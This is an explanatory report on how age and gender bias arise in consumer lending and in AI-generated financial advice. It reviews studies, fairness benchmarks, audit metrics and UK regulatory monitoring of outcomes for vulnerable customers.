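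No American law requires lenders to refuse a 70-year-old a mortgage, so none of this gap is legally required. The law does permit a refusal when the lender has assessed the individual case and found that the house would not cover the debt if the borrower died. Nobody has measured how much of the gap these refusals account for. The rest might reflect financial trouble that the data don't record, since people who still want a mortgage in retirement may be unusually short of money. Amornsiripanitch warns that the results can't show whether any lender used age in its decisions or broke the law.

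Older borrowers also pay slightly higher interest rates. Among refinancing borrowers whose loans Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac bought, those aged 70 and over paid about 0.08 percentage points more than those under 30 with the same lender in the same neighbourhood. That is about $220 a year on the sample's average loan. The borrower's credit risk is a poor explanation for the difference, because these two government-sponsored companies take on most of the default risk and charge lenders a fee from a published grid that doesn't include age. In a survey of borrowers, those aged 70 and over were 13 percentage points less likely than those under 30 to have checked elsewhere that their terms were reasonable. A lender that charges more to people who don't shop around may not be breaking any rule on age, but it can't justify the difference by risk.

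*Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues, 2021) found stronger evidence of bias at a British high-cost lender. The firm assigned applicants to loan officers more or less at random, and some officers were stricter than others. This made it possible to estimate the profit on loans to borderline applicants, whom a lenient officer would approve and a strict one would refuse. If officers held everyone to the same standard, these loans should be equally profitable in every group. Loans to borderline older applicants were more profitable in the long run than loans to borderline younger ones, so officers had been holding older applicants to a higher standard.

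The researchers found no bias when they used the short-term measure by which the firm judged its officers, which suggests that the firm's incentives caused the bias. They calculated that a machine-learning model trained to predict long-run profit could remove the bias and earn the firm more money. No law required the bias, and the lender had no commercial reason to want it.

### Were borrowers under 21 a greater risk?

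Lawmakers adopted the under-21 rule partly out of concern that young people get into trouble with credit cards. Debbaut, Ghent and Kudlyak (2013) tested this in *Are Young Borrowers Bad Borrowers?*, using a large national sample of credit records from 2005 to 2008, before the rule existed. A 23-year-old cardholder was about 15 percentage points more likely than an 18-year-old, and 8 points more likely than a 19-year-old, to have a serious default on record, such as a payment at least 90 days late or a bankruptcy.

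These differences arise partly because a person who got a card last month can't yet be 90 days behind. Adjusting for how long people had held a card cut the differences to 9 points and 3 points. Defaults also stay on record for years. When the researchers counted only new defaults across all ages, cardholders aged 18 to 20 were no less likely to default than people in their twenties, and the rate peaked in middle age. The youngest were a month or two late on payments slightly more often, but their median credit limit was only $1,000, and a missed payment on a small balance is easier to make up.

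People who had cards before 21 were not a random sample of their age group, since they had chosen to apply and a lender had accepted them. Debbaut and colleagues used the new law to study them, looking at 22-year-olds who had first got a card at 21. In 2009 the law had not made any of these 22-year-olds wait, but by 2012 some had waited only because of it. After allowing for general changes over those years, the researchers found that people delayed by the law were less likely to default seriously than those who would have waited anyway. So the law kept out some of the lower-risk borrowers. It is much less clear how the others would have done with a card at 19.

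Debbaut, Ghent and Kudlyak (2016), in *The CARD Act and Young Borrowers*, estimate that the rule reduced the share of people under 21 with a card by 8 percentage points, or 15%. To get this estimate, they compared the change between 2008 and 2010 for people just young enough to be affected with the change for people a few years older. Cardholders under 21 were 35% more likely to have a co-signer.

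Refusals that the law required explain only part of the 8 points. The same part of the act banned issuers from sending preapproved offers to people under 21 and from recruiting customers on college campuses, so some young people probably never applied. Some students seem to have borrowed elsewhere. *When Consumer Financial Protection Spills Over* finds that the limits on campus marketing raised student-loan borrowing by 8.4%, and by 14% among less affluent students.

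An auditor shouldn't blame a card issuer for the part of the gap that the law requires, even though the evidence on defaults gives the rule little support. The issuer can't waive the rule for a 20-year-old with a good credit score and no income. But it would still have to explain a gap between 20-year-olds and 30-year-olds who all had enough income of their own to qualify.

### Length of credit history

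Lenders may also consider how long an applicant has used credit, which necessarily tracks age because younger people have had less time to build a record. The under-21 rule strengthens this link. ABA Banking Journal (2019) reported research finding that people subject to the rule opened their first credit account 6.4 months later than those too old for it to apply, and that the effect on access was probably greater for people from less privileged backgrounds. *Consumption, Credit, and the Missing Young*, published by the Boston Fed, reports that the share of young adults with no credit record rose after the act and that this increase had only partly reversed by 2018. A lender that scores 27-year-olds on the length of their credit history may therefore give some of them lower scores because a law stopped them from getting a card at 20.

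Whether credit history should count as much as it does in credit scores depends on what it predicts. Debbaut and colleagues found that young cardholders with more experience were less likely to be a month or two late on payments but more likely to default seriously, because they had more time to build up debt. Their credit scores still rose with experience.

A long credit history may not reflect the applicant's own behaviour. Parents can add a child to their credit card as an "authorised user", and the account then appears on the child's record. Money (2026) describes a study by academics at Rice and the University of Wisconsin–Madison that used 16 years of credit records. Young adults who were authorised users on a relative's card scored about 30 points higher than others their age, despite having no credit activity of their own, but turned out to be riskier borrowers. A lender that treats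 a long history as evidence of experience is therefore partly rewarding applicants for having parents with good credit.

This makes length of history an awkward factor to hold fixed in a test of conditional parity. If an auditor compares 25-year-olds and 55-year-olds with the same length of history, the 55-year-olds will all have unusually short records, as recent immigrants do, or widows whose husbands held all the accounts. The auditor would learn little from equal approval rates in this comparison about how the lender treats most people of either age. It would be more informative to check whether length of history predicts repayment among people of the same age. If 35-year-olds with ten-year records repay no better than those with three-year records, the lender has little reason to use length of history except as a proxy for age.

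Even that finding would not necessarily mean that an American lender had violated Regulation B, which since July 2026 has covered neutral factors only when a lender intentionally uses them as proxies for protected characteristics. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* explains that mortgage applicants can still challenge the effects of a neutral rule under the Fair Housing Act. But age is not one of the characteristics that act protects.

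### The age split in the German Credit data

Researchers often test fairness methods on German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 loans. In 2019, the statistician Ulrike Grömping traced the data to loans that a bank in southern Germany made between 1973 and 1975. Studies of age bias in the data commonly divide the borrowers at 25 and treat the younger group as disadvantaged. Of the 190 borrowers aged 25 or under, 110 (58%) are labeled "good", compared with 590 of the 810 older borrowers (73%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, which would narrowly fail the four-fifths rule.

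The split at 25 comes from a 2009 paper, *Classifying without Discriminating*, rather than from a law. Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders used it because their analysis showed the largest gap there, and later researchers and software toolkits copied it. It matches neither of the American thresholds, 21 and 62, and Germany had no general law against age discrimination in services until 2006, three decades after the bank made these loans. The split most resembles the commercial practice of giving applicants aged 25 and under their own scorecard, which lenders adopted to predict repayment more accurately rather than to protect the young.

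The label "good" means that the borrower kept to the loan agreement. All 1,000 people in the file had already received their loans, so the 15-point gap is a difference in repayment. Because the file contains no refused applicants, it can't be used to determine whether the bank treated young applicants unfairly. The repayment rates are also artificial. Grömping notes that whoever assembled the data oversampled bad loans, which make up 30% of the file but normally made up about 5% of the bank's loans.

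A method that passes a test on German Credit by giving both age groups the same share of favourable predictions removes a difference that US law allows a sound scoring system to use. These age groups are also poorly suited to finding the difference that Regulation B forbids. They put 63-year-olds with 30-year-olds, so an audit might not reveal that a model deducts points from everyone over 62.

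## What have audits of AI financial advice found?

No record shows which investment advice was suitable, so researchers audit AI advisers by giving them many client profiles and measuring how the recommendations change with the client's details. They have found that chatbots rely heavily on how much risk clients say they want to take, and often much less on facts that determine how much risk they can afford. Most bias tests for language models, the software behind chatbots, would not detect this, because a model can pass them by treating everyone alike.

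### How the benchmarks define bias

In mid-2024, Wang, Phan and colleagues reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions for language models (*Fairness through Difference Awareness*, 2025). They found that 32 reward a model for ignoring differences between groups. Only three both specify what a good answer is and require the model to recognise a difference.

One of the 32 is DiscrimEval (Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), the test mentioned earlier that asks about both loans and dates. A model gets a perfect score only if the person's age, race and gender never affect its chance of answering "yes". DiscrimEval scores age differences the same way in every decision, although age can be relevant to a date or a loan and is much harder to defend as a factor in most hiring decisions. The test is now mainly of historical interest, because GPT-4o was close to a perfect score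 by late 2024.

Wang and colleagues built eight new sets of questions. Each set has 1,000 questions where the right answer distinguishes between two groups and 1,000 where it doesn't. The model can pick either group or answer that there is no difference, which gives six possible counts across the two types of question.

| | Picks the first group | Picks the second group | Answers "no difference" |
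|---|---|---|---|
| The first group is the right answer | A | B | C |
| "No difference" is the right answer | D | E | F |

The first measure, difference awareness, is the proportion of real differences that the model gets right:

DiffAware = A / (A + B + C).

The second, contextual awareness, falls when the model sees differences where there are none:

CtxtAware = A / (A + D + E).

If a model gets 600 of the first 1,000 questions right and wrongly picks a group in 200 of the second 1,000, its DiffAware score is 0.6 and its CtxtAware score is 600/(600 + 200), or 0.75. Random guessing scores a third on both. A model that always answers "no difference" has a DiffAware score of zero, although it would do very well on most older benchmarks.

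One of the eight sets covers American law as of the end of 2024. A team member with legal training wrote 66 scenarios based on case law, and the team reworded each about 15 times. In one, a shop bans its staff from wearing anything on their heads, and the model has to distinguish a baseball cap, which the shop may refuse, from a hijab, which it generally has to accommodate. In another, a synagogue may restrict its search for an executive director to Reform Jews. The law requires the shop to make an exception but only permits the synagogue to make one. The scoring doesn't separate the two cases. None of the eight sets covers financial advice, where an auditor would have to separate them.

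### Telling a model to be unbiased

Wang and colleagues tested ten models between September and December 2024, all now old. The two that looked fairest on existing benchmarks, GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b, rarely scored above 0.75 on the new measures. More capable models scored higher on CtxtAware but not on DiffAware.

The researchers then tried four prompts that other teams had proposed for reducing bias. In one, they told the model that it was illegal to take any protected characteristic into account. These prompts lowered the DiffAware score in nearly every case. A model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would now answer that there was no difference between the sexes. Prompts that encouraged the models to notice differences led them to report more differences that didn't exist.

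A firm that added a similar instruction to an advice chatbot might do better in a parity audit while giving worse advice to clients whose age was a clue to what they needed.

These scores also depend a lot on the prompt that introduces the questions. In *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026), Gemma 2 scored between 0.22 and 0.34 for difference awareness on the legal questions, depending on which of 22 prompts was used. On questions about affirmative action, the range was 0.02 to 0.83. A score from one prompt is therefore poor evidence of what a model can do.

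Newer models may be able to recognise legitimate differences but default to equal treatment because it is easier. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, tested this idea on ten models, including the recent GPT-5.6-Luna. They first asked each model whether the situation justified different treatment, then asked for a decision. Of the five prompting methods compared, this one gave the best difference-awareness score in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set. But some models defaulted to equal treatment in the first step, and correcting that step didn't always improve the final decision. The study left out the legal questions, which are the closest to an auditor's work.

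Training can make the problem better or worse. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a study done mostly at Meta, examined reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to produce answers that a second model scores highly. Standard training of this kind raised the average quality of answers but widened the differences in quality between demographic groups. The researchers then wrote about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differed only in race or gender, and labelled whether the difference mattered to the task. They penalised unequal quality only where race or gender didn't matter, which reduced the unwanted differences, and the models still adapted their answers where it did. The same approach would take more work for age, because so many financial questions would need careful labelling.

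### One answer outweighs the rest

In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) asked four GPT models to advise 1,000 invented clients. Each profile gave the client's age (25 to 75), income, savings, debts, dependants, investment timeline, risk tolerance and a few other details. The models had to divide each client's money among 20 products, such as index funds, bonds and savings accounts.

The researchers didn't need to know the right portfolio for anyone. They argued that, whatever it is, it should depend on more than one fact about the client. To find out which facts mattered, they trained a simpler statistical model, called a surrogate, to predict the chatbot's allocations from the profiles. They then measured how much of the surrogate's predictive weight each fact carried. If s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_k are these weights, which add up to 1, the concentration is

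FC = s₁² + s₂² + … + s_k².

FC ranges from 1/k, when all k facts count equally, to 1, when only one fact counts. For the amount GPT-4o put into shares, risk tolerance carried 88.2% of the weight. FC was 0.78, which is the square of 0.882 after rounding, so the other facts about the client added almost nothing to it. The surrogate explained 88% of the variation in these allocations, so it approximated GPT-4o's behavior well.

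| Model | Weight of risk tolerance in the allocation to shares | The same, when the model had to search the web first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.2% | 80.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 68.9% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 53.5% | 62.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.3% | 51.1% |

Ross and Lo summarise the range as 57% to 88% across most models, although their detailed figures go slightly lower. GPT-5.4 used more of the profile than GPT-4o did. Its cash allocations depended most on the client's liquid assets, which is sensible, whereas GPT-4o's still depended mainly on risk tolerance. Web search made the GPT-5.4 models' portfolios more similar across clients.

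Risk tolerance measures only a client's willingness to take risk, but suitability rules also cover capacity, meaning whether the client could afford a loss. A client may enjoy risk but have very little capacity for it because they need the money for a house next year.

An advice tool that ignores capacity can look fair by age. Suppose the firm with 1,000 younger and 1,000 older clients replaces its advice tool with one that asks only whether the client is comfortable with risk, and offers a growth portfolio to everyone who says yes. Suppose also that 60% say yes, whatever their age or horizon. The new tool passes unconditional parity because it offers growth portfolios to 60% of each age group. It passes the substitution test because it doesn't use age, and conditional parity because the rate is 60% for both age groups at each horizon. All three tests only compare age groups, so they don't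 detect advice that is equally bad for both. The new tool offers growth portfolios to 540 of the 900 clients who need their money soon, compared with 90 under the original tool.

The study's design would hide the age gap in even a good adviser's recommendations. Ross and Lo made the clients' characteristics almost independent of each other so that they could separate the effect of each one. A 70-year-old in their sample should therefore be about as likely as a 30-year-old to have a timeline of more than 30 years. An adviser who considered only timeline would recommend similar portfolios to old and young clients in this sample, even though the same adviser would recommend very different ones to real clients of those ages.

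These results are good evidence that the models used few of the facts they had, but weaker evidence that particular clients got unsuitable advice. Stated risk tolerance is a legitimate factor, and Fieberg and colleagues considered a similar reliance on it broadly appropriate in an earlier study. The weights are also averages, so a model could give little weight to timeline overall and still keep the few clients with urgent needs out of shares.

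Human advisers may not tailor advice much better than chatbots do. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) cites *Retail Financial Advice: Does One Size Fit All?* (Foerster and colleagues, 2017) as evidence that human advisers often give similar portfolios to clients with different profiles. It also cites Rumpf and colleagues (2026), who found that a language model responded to stated risk tolerance about three times as strongly as human advisers did. A chatbot that neglects age and investment horizon may therefore be no worse than the human adviser it replaces.

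### Advice on questions that people actually ask

Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, asked about 1,000 American adults to write their own requests for help with spending and investing. Only 34% mentioned a dollar amount when describing their finances. The researchers gave these requests to GPT-5.2, used a second model to turn its replies into numbers, and simulated what would happen to people who followed the advice every year from age 22.

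The recommended portfolios held about 65% in shares on average. This percentage fell with age after about 45, though less steeply than in a typical target-date fund. The survey respondents' own percentage in shares varied little with age. If they all followed the chatbot, an age gap would appear, with older people holding a smaller percentage in shares, as standard financial theory recommends.

It's unclear how much of this pattern comes from the model's use of age. The simulation gave older clients requests written by older people, whose concerns may differ from those of younger people. In Ross and Lo's study, every profile stated a risk tolerance, which the models could easily rely on. The two results are compatible if a chatbot gives age more weight when the client hasn't said how much risk they want.

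The advice was less sensitive to other circumstances. More than 98% of the withdrawals GPT-5.2 recommended in retirement were at or below 4% of the client's savings, in line with a popular rule of thumb. This resembles the standard assumptions that the British regulator criticised in 2024. When simulated clients lost their jobs, their income fell by about half and the recommended spending fell by a similar percentage, even if they had enough savings to cut back less. Adding the missing facts to people's requests barely changed this. A much more structured request, which asked for professional advice based on lifetime planning, made the recommended spending steadier.

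Choukhmane and colleagues also found that requests written by women led to portfolios with 2.9 percentage points less in shares over a working life, and to 4.1% less wealth at 60. To find out why, they took the 83% of requests that didn't reveal the writer's gender and added either "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. They then estimated

Y = β_D × (a woman wrote the request) + β_S × (the label says "woman") + group effects,

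where Y is the change in the percentage of the portfolio that the model recommends holding in diversified shares. The group effects ensure that the comparison is between simulated clients of similar age, income and employment status. β_D captures what men and women write, and β_S captures how the model responds to the label.

β_D was −0.96 percentage points and β_S was −0.54. About two-thirds of the combined gap of 1.5 points therefore came from the content of the requests and one-third from the label. The same experiment with race found no clear effect from the labels.

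The part of the difference in advice that comes from the gender label is hard to justify, because the client's situation is the same in both versions. If anything, women's longer average lives would be a reason for them to hold more in shares. The part that comes from the requests needs more investigation. Women wrote more about debt and safe products, and men more about stocks and investment strategy. Someone with expensive debts should probably invest less, so some of that difference in advice may be suitable. But a model might also treat a hesitant tone as a sign of low risk tolerance, even if the client has thirty years to invest. A gender substitution test would miss this because it changes the label but not the tone.

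There was a similar gap by financial knowledge. Requests from people who got at least one of five financial-literacy questions wrong led to 4.1% less wealth at 60, mainly because the model recommended fewer shares. Low financial capability can make a customer vulnerable, so a British firm using such a chatbot would have to consider whether the chatbot was giving weaker advice to the people who most needed help.

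### How much does the advice vary by itself?

A chatbot can give different answers to the same request, so part of any gap may be chance. When Choukhmane and colleagues sent each request five times, the recommended percentage in shares had a median standard deviation of 6.5 points, twelve times the 0.54-point effect of the gender label. With that much variation, an auditor testing a single client would need more than 1,000 runs with each label to distinguish a 0.54-point gap clearly from chance. The researchers could detect it because they averaged across 1,000 simulated working lives.

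Repeating a request changes the answer less when the request is simple and the answer is a single number. Bakshi and colleagues asked seven recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, what percentage of a household's financial assets should be in shares. Sending the same profile twice changed the answer by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points on average.

Changes in clients' answers caused more variation in the recommendations than the model did. Bakshi and colleagues used a survey that asked the same American households about their willingness to take risks in 2007 and again in 2009, and 41% chose a different answer the second time. For 800 of these households, the researchers changed only that answer in the profile. When the answer had changed, the recommendation moved by 24 to 35 points, depending on the model.

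Some of the households had probably changed their minds, especially since the financial crisis fell between the two interviews. But people also answer such questions inconsistently. Let ρ be the correlation between the two answers and R² the proportion of the variation in answers that the household's other facts predict. If inconsistency explains all the changes, a careful adviser should multiply the unexpected part of an answer by

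λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²).

With ρ at 0.47 and R² at 0.21, λ is 0.33, so the adviser should respond to only a third of any change in the answer. By this standard, the models overreacted by a factor of 2.4 to 3.3. The estimate depends on several assumptions, including how the models would respond to a perfectly reliable answer. If the answers were much more reliable (ρ = 0.8), six of the seven models would still overreact, but only by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5.

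The same study contains the clearest evidence on age. The researchers tried every answer on a scale from 0 to 10 for another 100 households. With a 10, the boldest answer, the models recommended putting about 85% in shares for clients under 40 and 55% for those aged 60 and over. With a 0, the most cautious, they recommended almost no shares to anyone. An auditor who tested only cautious clients would therefore miss the 30-point age gap among bold ones. The main profiles gave no time horizon, so a model could only infer it from age.

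The models' advice to older clients also varies less, because the models limit how much those clients hold in shares. Across the 800 households, the difference between the two recommendations averaged 20 points for clients under 40 and 10 points for those aged 60 and over. A long horizon can justify recommending more shares to younger clients, but not giving them advice that depends more on the day they ask.

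When the researchers tried to fix this by warning the models that the risk answer was unreliable, most models gave less weight to that answer and more to age. In Mistral Large 4, the variation in advice due to age doubled. The warning also moved everyone's recommendations towards the middle. For clients who had refused to take any financial risk, the average recommended allocation to shares rose from 4% to 22%.

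Asking the client worked much better. In a scripted test with 200 households, the adviser noticed that the client's answer had changed and asked about it. If the client said the new answer was a mistake, the unwanted movement in the advice fell from 33.5 points to 1.9. The advice still moved by the full amount if the client said the change was deliberate. Real clients may answer less clearly than scripted ones.

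### When the model has to invent the client's finances

*The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (Mahajan, 2026) contains 31,734 pieces of advice from GPT-4o for invented people in India. The request stayed the same, while the person's gender, age, caste, education, employment and location varied. The profiles didn't include how much money anyone had, and GPT-4o had to estimate each person's wealth, monthly income and savings, both now and after following its advice.

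In the main set of profiles, men started with 60% more than otherwise identical women in the three amounts combined and finished with 47% more, so most of the gap existed before any advice. The projected gain from following the advice was about 122,000 rupees for men and 98,000 for women, a difference of 24%. After the advice, people from the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, two officially recognised groups with a long history of exclusion, had about 113,000 rupees less than people in the "General" category. For the Other Backward Classes, another recognised disadvantaged group, the gap was about 73,000 rupees.

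A guess that women have less money may be accurate on average and still lead to bad advice for a particular woman. Mahajan used a second language model to compare the replies and found that men more often got suggestions about investing and starting a business, while women more often got suggestions about cautious saving and community groups. A simple keyword count showed much smaller differences. Replies to matched men and women had an average text similarity of only 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1, but GPT-4o answered each profile only once, so there is no way to tell how much of the difference in wording came from gender and how much from chance.

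The averages also exaggerate the typical gap. The median man started with 27,000 rupees and the median woman with 25,000, a difference of 8%, so a minority of very wealthy profiles must account for much of the 60% gap in averages. When Mahajan added the person's district, the gap in starting resources fell to 2.5%, which she takes as a sign that the model relies less on gender when it knows where someone lives. But according to the dataset's counts, everyone in the district set was 25 years old, while ages in the main set ranged from 18 to 70. Among 25-year-olds in the main set, the median man and woman already started with the same amount. Age could therefore explain much of the apparent effect of location.

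The comparisons by age mostly reflect the wealth GPT-4o assigned to people of different ages. It assigned about 14,000 rupees to the average 25-year-old and about 699,000 to the average 70-year-old. After the advice, these figures rose to 58,000 and 800,000. The younger person's wealth grew by 321% and the older person's by 14%, which looks like bias against the old, but the older person gained 101,000 rupees and the younger one 44,000, which looks like bias against the young. Neither comparison shows whether the advice was suitable, because the profiles don't include a savings goal or a time horizon. To test suitability, an auditor would have to use profiles of different ages with the same stated wealth and vary when the money is needed.

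## If treatment must differ, what should be equal?

An auditor who accepts that 35-year-olds and 70-year-olds often need different portfolios still needs something to compare. The auditor could test for equal treatment of clients in the same situation, equal error rates, or equally good outcomes. The original advice tool passes the first test, but a tool that gave everyone the same bad advice would pass it too, so the auditor also has to look at error rates and outcomes.

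### Equal error rates and unequal harm

Suppose the auditor counts a growth portfolio as right for every client with a long horizon and wrong for everyone else. This is cruder than the firm's approach, since some clients with short horizons have plenty of money elsewhere, but it lets the auditor check each recommendation against a clear answer.

| | Younger clients | Older clients |
|---|---|---|
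| Long-horizon clients offered growth (true positive rate) | 640 of 800 (80%) | 240 of 300 (80%) |
| Short-horizon clients offered growth (false positive rate) | 20 of 200 (10%) | 70 of 700 (10%) |
| Share of all clients offered an unsuitable growth portfolio | 2% | 7% |
| Share of all clients who miss a suitable growth portfolio | 16% | 6% |
| Growth recommendations that are right | 97% | 77% |

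The tool satisfies error-rate parity because its true and false positive rates are the same for both age groups. But older clients are three and a half times as likely to be steered into an unsuitable growth portfolio, because more of them have short horizons and the same 10% error rate therefore affects a larger share of them. Overall, the tool is still wrong more often about younger clients (18%) than older ones (13%), mostly because it is too cautious with the young.

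Which of these gaps matters more depends on the harm. Let G be the harm from an unsuitable growth portfolio and C the harm from needless caution. The average harm per client is

0.02G + 0.16C for the younger group, and

0.07G + 0.06C for the older group.

These are equal when G = 2C, so older clients fare worse only if an unsuitable growth portfolio does more than twice as much harm as a needlessly cautious one.

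It isn't obvious whether it does. Someone who needs £50,000 next year and loses a third of it is about £17,000 short. Someone who leaves £50,000 for 30 years at 2% instead of 5% ends up with about £125,000 less. But the cautious investor can switch next year and lose little, while the other client has no time to recover. If the firm regularly reviews its clients' portfolios, an auditor should probably worry more about the 7%. If nobody looks at a cautious portfolio again for decades, the 16% could be the bigger problem.

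The gap between 97% and 77% matters most when someone relies on a recommendation without checking it. A human adviser who approves the tool's suggestions may learn from younger clients that growth is nearly always right, and then approve it in the 23% of older clients' cases where it is wrong.

Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, offer a general way to make these choices. They ask how much each decision helps or harms the person, which groups to compare, who has an equal claim to the benefit, and what a just distribution would look like. If d is the decision (1 for yes) and y the right answer, a person's benefit is

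u = w₁₁dy + w₁₀d(1 − y) + w₀₁(1 − d)y + w₀₀(1 − d)(1 − y).

Each w is the value of one combination of decision and right answer. In the calculation above, w₁₀ is −G, w₀₁ is −C and the other two are zero. Unconditional parity corresponds to setting w₁₁ and w₁₀ to 1 and the others to zero, which treats a growth portfolio as equally good for everyone who gets it.

Their example is a cancer drug with bad side effects for some patients. They value a year with untreated cancer at −0.4, a year with side effects at −0.8, and a year with neither at 0. A patient with probability p of avoiding side effects gains from treatment, on average, only if −0.8(1 − p) is greater than −0.4, which means p must be above 0.5. If a hospital treats everyone above that threshold, and minority patients are more likely to suffer side effects, it will treat a smaller share of them. To equalise treatment rates by treating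 more minority patients, it would have to give the drug to some who would be better off without it.

### Reducing the harm as well as the gap

The advice firm could close the gap between 2% and 7% by putting 50 more younger clients into unsuitable growth portfolios. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this "levelling down" and argue that many fairness methods encourage it because they measure only the difference between groups. The paper proposes setting a limit on harm that applies to every group.

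Suppose the firm lets no more than 3% of short-horizon clients in either age group get a growth portfolio. Unsuitable growth portfolios would fall from 20 to at most 6 among younger clients and from 70 to at most 21 among older ones. Older clients would still face more of this risk than younger ones, but both groups would be better off, and the firm would not need a different rule for each age group.

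Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, goes further and argues that equal false positive rates have nothing to do with fairness. He imagines a caving trip that is too dangerous for people over six feet tall. The organisers can't measure anyone's height, so they exclude people with long strides. A given stride predicts height equally well for men and women. Among people short enough to go, the rule wrongly excludes 20 of the 100 women and 40 of the 80 men. The men's error rate is higher because more men are close to or over six feet tall. To equalise the rates, the organisers would have to admit some men while turning away women with the same stride and the same chance of being too tall.

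Long holds that a fair procedure sets its threshold by giving proper weight to the interests of everyone a mistake might harm. On a related statistical point, *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) concludes that differences in error rates reveal more about how risk varies within each group than about the quality of the decisions.

The same thing can happen in financial advice. Suppose a tool offers growth portfolios to 90% of clients with more than 20 years to invest and 50% of those with 10 to 20 years, whatever their age. Of the 800 younger clients with at least 10 years to invest, 600 have more than 20 years, so 640 get the offer, or 80%. Of the 300 older clients with at least 10 years, only 50 have more than 20, so 170 get the offer, or 57%. The tool treats clients with the same horizon alike, but its true positive rate is 23 points lower for older clients.

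Error rates are more useful when the firm's records are worse for one group. Long's argument holds only if a score means the same thing for everyone, and the guessing tool fails this condition because it records a short horizon for every older client. Comparing error rates by clients' true horizons would reveal the problem.

### Outcomes as good as other customers'

Britain's Consumer Duty puts more weight on outcomes. According to the FCA's *Delivering good outcomes for customers in vulnerable circumstances* (2025), firms should make sure vulnerable customers receive "outcomes as good as those for other customers". They should also act if one group gets worse outcomes than another from the same product.

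Investment advice is better compared by whether each client got what they needed, because different clients can't sensibly be expected to get the same result. A 70-year-old in cash will probably earn less than a 35-year-old in shares, and that may be right for both. The older client might need to have the full £50,000 in three years, while the younger one might need to be on course for retirement.

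The FCA asked 29 firms how they monitored outcomes for vulnerable customers, and most couldn't show that their monitoring was effective. Some had not decided what a good outcome was, and others lacked detailed enough data. Firms often measured processes instead, such as whether staff had followed procedure on calls.

The FCA also surveyed 725 firms, of which 88% reported full or strong action to train staff. Only 49% frequently used feedback from vulnerable customers, and 29% tracked referrals to extra support and how many people took it up. The survey was voluntary, according to the FCA's *Firms' treatment of customers in vulnerable circumstances*, so the firms that answered may have been more interested in the subject than most.

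Complaints were the most common source of data, used by 79% of the firms, but they are a poor measure of investment advice. A client whose unsuitable portfolio has gone up has little reason to complain, and a client who doesn't understand the portfolio may not know there is a problem.

The FCA's *Outcomes monitoring* (2026), published in July, describes many of the same weaknesses. One firm set a pass rate for its reviews of client files but couldn't consistently explain why that rate indicated good outcomes. Another combined all its vulnerable customers into one group because it had too few to divide by health, finances or life events. The group's average could look fine if bereaved customers did well and customers with dementia did badly. The review also found better practice, including a firm that defined a good outcome for each main product and each stage of using it. The two reviews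 covered different firms in different ways, so they can't show whether the industry has improved.

The FCA's 2025 guidance includes a worked example for a mortgage broker, with checks that staff recommended "the correct product". This is a reasonable test for mortgages, where a reviewer can look for the cheapest loan that meets the customer's needs, but it is much harder to say which portfolio is correct.

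### What can replace a right answer?

Ross and Lo point out that reasonable advisers disagree about how to divide a client's savings. There are several substitutes for a right answer, and each can fail in a different way.

One option is to set a range of acceptable portfolios for clients in similar circumstances. The auditor might accept up to 20% in shares for a client who needs the money in three years, and between 60% and 100% for one who needs it in thirty. This avoids false precision, but it can hide differences between groups within the range. If men with thirty-year horizons got 95% in shares and similar women got 65%, every recommendation would pass. The auditor should therefore also compare the groups' averages, and whoever chose the limits should be able to defend them.

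A panel of experts can consider details that a range leaves out, but experts disagree too. A common measure of agreement is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two reviewers each approve 80% of recommendations. They would agree 68% of the time by chance, so a κ of 0.5 means they agree 84% of the time. Across the firm's 2,000 clients, they would disagree about 320 recommendations, slightly more than the 310 mistakes in the earlier calculation. A small difference between age groups could depend on which reviewer's judgments the auditor used.

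Replacing the experts with language models doesn't solve this. Ross and Lo had two models compare the explanations that other models gave for their investment advice, and the average κ was between 0.44 and 0.58. Chhun and colleagues consider AI judges poorly suited to assessing bias, partly because the judges may share the biases of the system they are evaluating.

Economists can calculate a best portfolio with a life-cycle model, which plans saving and spending over a person's whole life. In the simplest textbook version of the investment problem, the best proportion to hold in shares is

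(expected return on shares − return on cash) / (risk aversion × variance of returns).

If shares earn 4 percentage points more than cash and their returns have a standard deviation of 20%, the optimal allocation to shares is 50% for someone with a risk aversion of 2 and 25% for someone with a risk aversion of 4. If shares earn 6 points more, the allocations are 75% and 37.5%. Nobody knows the future return on shares, and few clients could state their risk aversion as a number.

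This formula doesn't include a time horizon. More detailed models often recommend fewer shares for older people because they have fewer years of wages ahead of them. Such a model might reject a growth portfolio for a retired 70-year-old who is investing for a grandchild, although the auditor's simple rule would approve it. It is safer to run a model with many plausible assumptions and flag only advice that looks bad under nearly all of them.

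The least disputable substitute is a count of clear rule breaches. Few people would defend a recommendation that the firm made without asking about the client's finances, or one that locked up money the client needed the next month. But serious breaches may be too rare to compare groups reliably. If an auditor found 10 among 1,000 younger clients and 20 among 1,000 older ones, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large more than 5% of the time.

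A practical audit could count breaches, check whether the remaining advice falls within a range, and send borderline cases to a panel. It should record too much caution as carefully as too much risk. Obvious breaches usually involve too much risk, so an auditor who counted only those might find the unsuitable growth portfolios but overlook the 220 clients who missed out on a suitable one.

### Protection or access?

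Europe's "protection through abstention" and the AI Act's focus on people who are wrongly refused reflect the same choice between two kinds of mistake. Chhun and colleagues add a qualification for essential services. In France, for example, anyone without a bank account has the right to open one at a bank that the central bank designates.

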